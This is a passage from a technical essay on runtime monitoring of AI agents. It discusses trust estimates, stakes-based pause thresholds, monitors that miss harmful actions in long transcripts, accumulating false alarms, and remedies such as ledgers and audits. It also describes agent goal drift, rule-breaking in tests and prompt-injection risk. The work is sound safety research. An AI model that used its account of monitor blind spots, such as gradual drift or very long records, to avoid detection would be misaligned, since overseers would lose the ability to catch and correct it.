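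In simulations, this policy worked very well when conditions worsened suddenly. During 20 intervals of poor conditions, the agent had more authority than its readiness supported for an average of 0.8 intervals, compared with 9.8 under a rule that required three observations before raising or lowering authority. The policy did worse than that rule when the same decline took ten intervals. No single drop exceeded 0.10, so the policy never reduced authority, and the agent had too much for 18.2 intervals, compared with 10.3 under the other rule.

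The simulations used artificial signals and no real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule itself. Goal drift can be gradual, so a policy that reacts only to sharp drops would miss some of the most important cases. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low readiness has fallen, but they have not yet tested it. The company could apply this to the trust estimate by withdrawing database access whenever trust falls below 90%, however many steps the fall took.

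Their policy can also treat identical situations differently. In one test, two agents with the same current scores ended at levels 0 and 3 because they had started from different levels. Past conduct can justify some difference, but here an agent could keep its old level indefinitely while its readiness stayed in the middle range.

### When to recompute

The monitor should recompute the estimate after every step, because the arithmetic takes almost no compute and a delay can leave it too late to correct a problem. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose adviser checked its progress every five steps. At step 10 the agent had found the faulty code, but the adviser wrongly told it to keep exploring. The adviser recommended a fix after step 15, when the agent had already decided to submit without one.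 The paper's own system, LivePlan, applies fixed rules to every proposed step before it runs and consults a language model only when a rule finds a problem. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, LivePlan solved 34.1% of a set of software issues, compared with 28.8% with checks every five steps. Two other models gained less, 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points. The experiment measured success rather than safety, but a safety monitor that checks too late would also miss its chance to correct the agent.

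Checking more often creates more chances for false alarms unless the test is designed for repeated use. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard statistical test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm on 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, while a test designed for repeated use kept the rate near 3%. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the second kind of test to agents. According to the summary in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), it tracks how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. If this ratio is accurate, raising an alarm only when it reaches 20 limits the chance of any false alarm during a successful run to 5%, however long the run. With the update formula, if the monitor stops agents only when the chance of being off course reaches 90%, at most 10% of its stops should be premature, provided that its estimates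 of *h* and *d* are right.

Some events make *h* much larger for a single step, so they call for more than a routine update. Suppose an ordinary step has a 0.02% chance of sending the billing agent off course, but reading an outside document has a 2% chance. If the agent reads an outside document in one step out of 25, the average chance per step is still about 0.1%. For an agent that reads only the company's own code, the estimated chance of being off course would settle near 1%. Reading one outside document would raise it to 2.9%, and about half of the increase would remain after 35 clean steps. The same formula can therefore accommodate the view that length is the wrong variable, as long as the monitor knows what the agent has read.

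*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, lists three kinds of change that recur in research on monitoring: changes in memory or retrieved context, in tools, and in the environment or workload. Compaction belongs to the first kind. If the ban on touching the live customer database survives compaction word for word, the monitor has little reason to lower its trust. Otherwise, the monitor should review anything the agent did before the system restored the ban. Xie adds that a detected change may require recalibrating the monitor, since its old error rates apply to conditions that no longer hold.

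After an agent reads untrusted input, the system can also restrict what it can do. The monitor described in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) updates its state after every step and may withdraw a tool once the agent has read untrusted text. When the billing agent opens an unfamiliar package's documentation, the company could stop it from sending data outside. This protects the data even if the 2% estimate is badly wrong.

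The monitor needs to make a fresh estimate before the agent takes an action that can't be reversed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds each tool call, works out the state the system would be in afterwards, and blocks the call if that state would break a policy. The agent then gets an explanation and can try something else. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm that can run at several points, such as after a document search or a tool call, and can stop the agent, send the case to a person, or make the agent search again. Before a permanent deletion, the monitor might ask for new evidence, such as a list of exactly what the command would remove, instead of relying on a record of mostly edits.

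### The same trust at different stakes

Suppose the billing agent has settled at a 4.9% chance of being off course. An agent on course takes an unacceptable action on 0.05% of steps, by honest mistake, and one off course does so on 2.4%. The risk of the next action is then

0.951 × 0.05% + 0.049 × 2.4% ≈ 0.17%.

Whether the monitor should allow the action depends on how much harm it could do. The earlier limit of 0.2% was for an action that would do as much harm as 500 needless pauses. The table applies the same reasoning to three actions, assuming for simplicity that each carries the average risk.

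| Proposed action | Harm if unacceptable, in needless pauses | Pause if risk exceeds | Decision at 0.17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a test file | 20 | 5% | Allow |
| Change the code that calculates bills | 500 | 0.2% | Allow, narrowly |
| Delete a test database that has no backup | 20,000 | 0.005% | Pause |

No amount of good behaviour would change the decision about the database, because even an agent that was certainly on course would have a risk of 0.05%, ten times the limit. A backup would help, because the loss would no longer be permanent. If that reduced the harm to the equivalent of 20 needless pauses, the monitor could allow the deletion at the present level of trust.

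A weaker monitor would change the decision in the middle row. If *d* is 0.5% and the chance that the agent is off course has settled near 20%, the risk of the next action would be about 0.5%. The monitor should then pause the agent before it changes the billing code, but could still let it edit test files.

Some designs build the stakes into the trust score. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, for example, uses a cautious success rate for high-stakes decisions. This is a reasonable precaution when the record is short, but the cautious rate depends only on the record, so it would be the same for a serious mistake as for a catastrophic one. If the company instead keeps one trust estimate and changes the threshold with the stakes, it can distinguish between the two and more easily see whether a pause came from doubts about the agent or from the danger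 of the action.

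## Does the monitor judge long episodes as well as short ones?

The calculations for the billing agent have mostly kept the monitor's error rates fixed. But a monitor that reads the whole record has far more to read at step 200 than at step 5, so it may notice less of what matters.

If the monitor catches fewer faults late in an episode, a clean verdict there is weaker evidence than an early one, even if the agent has not changed.

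### Evidence that length affects monitors

*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) reported that leading models used as monitors missed harmful actions more often as coding transcripts grew. Language models often handle long inputs badly in other tasks too. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) showed that performance fell as the input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that long contexts still caused problems for leading open models when they searched for information.

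A monitor can also fail by becoming suspicious of everything. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested seven Claude models as monitors. The agent they watched had to work out from a user's emails how much she owed her friends, and then pay them. In the harmful runs it broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person. Each harmful run had a harmless counterpart that was otherwise almost the same. The monitors scored every run for suspicion from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

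suspicion gap = average score of harmful runs − average score of harmless runs.

If harmful runs average a score of 4.2 and harmless ones 1.9, the gap is 2.3. If both average 3.5, the gap is zero, and the scores are little help in finding harmful runs even though those runs score fairly high.

Counting only the harmful runs that a monitor flags would hide this problem. For example, in a simulated support desk from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of runs with certain faults. But it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because those faults had not changed the reply.

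In Yang and colleagues' study, monitors' scores stopped separating harmful runs from harmless ones when the runs were long. According to the abstract, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher scores than harmful ones once the record exceeded 30,000 tokens. In the results section, they make a milder claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless runs fell to nearly zero in runs of more than 50,000 tokens.

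Length may not be the only cause. The researchers made runs longer by adding email and file searches unrelated to the payments, which a monitor might reasonably treat as odd. The standard monitor's instructions also stated that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious, which probably made it worse at catching broken rules in runs of any length. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code may have held steady in long sessions partly because it doesn't read tool results or the agent's prose, so the record it reads grows more slowly.

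*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used runs that nobody had lengthened. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models tried to reproduce the labels. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. Some of this decline is unsurprising, because longer runs often come from harder tasks and offer more places where the first error could be. The errors were also ordinary mistakes, and even the longest type of task averaged only about 14 steps. Reasoning seemed to help, since Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed fairly stable with reasoning switched on but got much worse without it.

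Episode length affects monitors so differently that an average can mislead. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), average performance declined smoothly as sessions grew from 2 turns to 64, but no single monitor followed that curve. Two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. A company therefore has to test its own monitor on episodes as long as the ones it plans to run.

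### What TRACE's length test measured

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor intended to cope better with long records. One model, trained to preserve signs of danger, reads the whole run and compresses it into 16 lists of numbers. A second model reads the whole run together with these numbers and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. A rival monitor, MAGE, keeps a written memory of 512 tokens and updates it as the run proceeds, so it has to select what to keep before the rest of the run shows which details matter.

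When the researchers increased the added text from none to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's "safety rate" fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. The rate for an ordinary monitor, trained on the same examples without compression, fell below 50%.

The safety rate comes from Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, which tests how models respond to risky requests about long documents. A model answers each request twice, with the request placed before the document and then after it. A separate evaluator judges the answers, and

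safety rate = cases in which both answers are safe / all cases.

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.7% on this measure, compared with 89.9% when it received the requests without the documents. Part of that drop occurs because this measure requires two safe answers instead of one.

TRACE and MAGE, however, judge whether text is safe rather than answer requests. Hong and colleagues don't explain how they turned those judgements into a safety rate, so some of MAGE's fall from 78% to 55% could have come from false alarms rather than missed dangers. The fall does show that MAGE's results depended heavily on length.

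The test material was also unlike an agent's record. The researchers cut documents into paragraphs of about 100 words and lengthened the text by adding paragraphs in decreasing order of relevance. This is a reasonable way to test whether extra material distracts a monitor, but an agent's steps don't arrive in order of relevance. 8,000 words is also only about 11,000 tokens, well short of the lengths at which Yang and colleagues saw the suspicion gap collapse. TRACE's approach is promising, but it hasn't been shown to work on anything like the 200-step billing job.

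### How false alarms add up

A long episode also brings more false alarms, even if the monitor is as accurate at the end as at the beginning. If each clean step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 500 clean steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table gives the chance for other rates and lengths.

| False-alarm rate per step | 50 clean steps | 200 clean steps | 500 clean steps | 2,000 clean steps |
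|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 55% | 87% | over 99.9% |

If false alarms come in clusters, fewer episodes will contain one, but those that do will contain several.

The weight of a single alarm depends on the monitor's error rates at that step, so the table doesn't mean that an alarm at step 450 deserves less attention than one at step 5. But having at least one alarm is weaker evidence against a long episode than against a short one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, 1% of harmless 10-step episodes would have at least one alarm, compared with 39% of harmless 500-step episodes. A company that reviews finished runs should therefore take episode length into account when an episode has at least one alarm.

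Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, measured this effect by asking monitors for a verdict after every step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised at least one false alarm in 43.2% of sound runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job did so in 2.4%. If those runs had ten steps each, the trained model's rate would be about 0.24% per step, and it would flag about 70% of sound 500-step runs. Its low rate may also depend on familiar material, because the sound runs came from the same collection as its training data. The researchers also tested it on an outside collection, but that collection contained only failed runs, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on sound ones.

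As with *E-valuator*, a company can limit false alarms over the whole episode instead of at each step. Dubey ran the monitor on healthy episodes and set the alarm threshold to keep false alarms within a fixed limit. A company using this method should choose healthy episodes that are as long as its real ones. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a paper on automatic controllers, gives a mathematical limit that can also leave most of the permitted false-alarm risk for later steps. With a 5% limit over 500 steps, one setting allows at most a 1.8% chance of a false alarm by step 400, so the monitor needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm early on. For a language model, such guarantees would fail if long records made its scores less reliable in ways the method had not allowed for.

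### Remedies and their costs

Checking more often lets a monitor catch a fault sooner, but re-reading the record each time uses many more tokens. Suppose each step of the billing job adds 300 tokens. Reading the finished 200-step record once takes 60,000 tokens. Reading everything so far after every step takes about 6 million in total, and doing so after every tenth step takes about 630,000. But if the monitor checks only every tenth step, it may not notice an unacceptable action until nine steps later.

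Some of this computation is avoidable. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the agent's internal activations. When the monitor runs separately from the agent, it has to process the whole context at each check. If developers built it into the agent's own model, it could reuse work the model had already done and would add very little computation.

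A monitor that checks early also has to judge without knowing the outcome. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors that assessed a model's reasoning step by step missed 42% of faulty arguments, compared with 38% for monitors that saw the whole argument and its conclusion. A company might therefore check risky actions as they happen and review the complete record at the end. The final review can't prevent harm, but it may catch faults the earlier checks missed.

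Reminding the monitor what to check takes far fewer resources. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of the kinds it previously could not detect, and flagged none of 100 clean runs. These were simple simulated cases, so a long coding session would be harder. The system could repeat this instruction periodically as the monitor reads. Shen and colleagues' experiment with agents suggests that the system should also repeat the relevant rule in full, since telling a model to look for the rule helped much less. But a reminder to look for danger might make the monitor flag more harmless steps, so after adding one, the company should measure false alarms as well as detections.

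A structured ledger of relevant facts reduces how much the monitor has to assess at once. Yang and colleagues split the job between two models. The first reads the full record and extracts the facts into the ledger without judging them. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the suspicion gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in runs of more than 50,000 tokens.

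For the billing job, the system could update such a ledger after each step. The ledger might record the user's ban on touching the live database, the address of every database the agent connects to and whether each connection is still open. At step 150, the monitor could compare the ban with the connections without searching the steps in between.

If the first model leaves out a fact, however, the second can't take it into account. The ledger's neutral wording also sometimes made a dangerous pattern look harmless to the second model, though it did stop models from refusing to assess certain payments. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often refused because it took the request as asking for help with money laundering. The weakest monitor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little from the ledger on the harder kinds of violation. The comparison also favored the ledger, because its instructions were tailored to each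 kind of violation while the standard monitor's were general. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling a monitor what to look for.

TRACE avoids a written summary, but engineers can't read its compressed record to find out why it raised an alarm, whereas they can inspect and correct a ledger. TRACE also needed about twice as much memory as the ordinary trained monitor.

Whichever remedy a company chooses, someone has to investigate the remaining alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes training a second model to pick out probable false alarms, using runs that the monitor has already cleared as examples of safe behaviour. The paper notes that those examples may not resemble the safe runs that the monitor wrongly flags. If most false alarms come from long episodes and most cleared runs are short, the second model would have few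 relevant examples to learn from.

### Doubting the agent and doubting the verdict

Fewer alarms late in an episode could mean that the agent improves with time or that the monitor gets worse. To tell which, a company needs to estimate how many faults the monitor missed. The table gives invented results for 10,000 steps from each part of the billing job.

| Steps examined | Faults caught | Faults missed | Total fault rate | Share of faults missed |
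|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 18 | 2 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Late steps, if the monitor gets worse | 12 | 8 | 0.2% | 40% |
| Late steps, if the agent gets worse | 36 | 4 | 0.4% | 10% |

In the second row, alarms fall by a third although the agent makes just as many mistakes. In the third row, the monitor works as well as before, but the agent deserves less trust.

An independent check has to find the faults the monitor misses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a company can't safely carry them over from one agent to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample in which each item has a known chance of selection. It leaves the question of whether a run's length changes a judge's error rates to a planned experiment.

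Auditing every kind of step equally would be wasteful, because serious faults are rare. In the second row, people who reviewed 1,000 random late steps would expect to find fewer than one missed fault. The company could instead audit one in ten database commands and one in 200 ordinary edits. Each missed fault found among the commands would represent about ten, and each one found among the edits about 200. The company could also test the monitor on short and long recordings whose faults are already known.

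If the monitor turns out to be the problem, the company should give it a shorter record or a ledger, or add a second monitor. Taking permissions away from the agent would reduce the possible damage but leave the monitor just as unreliable. Until the monitor is fixed, a clean verdict late in an episode shouldn't be enough to approve an irreversible action. The agent may be as trustworthy as it was at step 5, but the company needs other evidence of that, such as a passing test suite or an engineer's review of the command.
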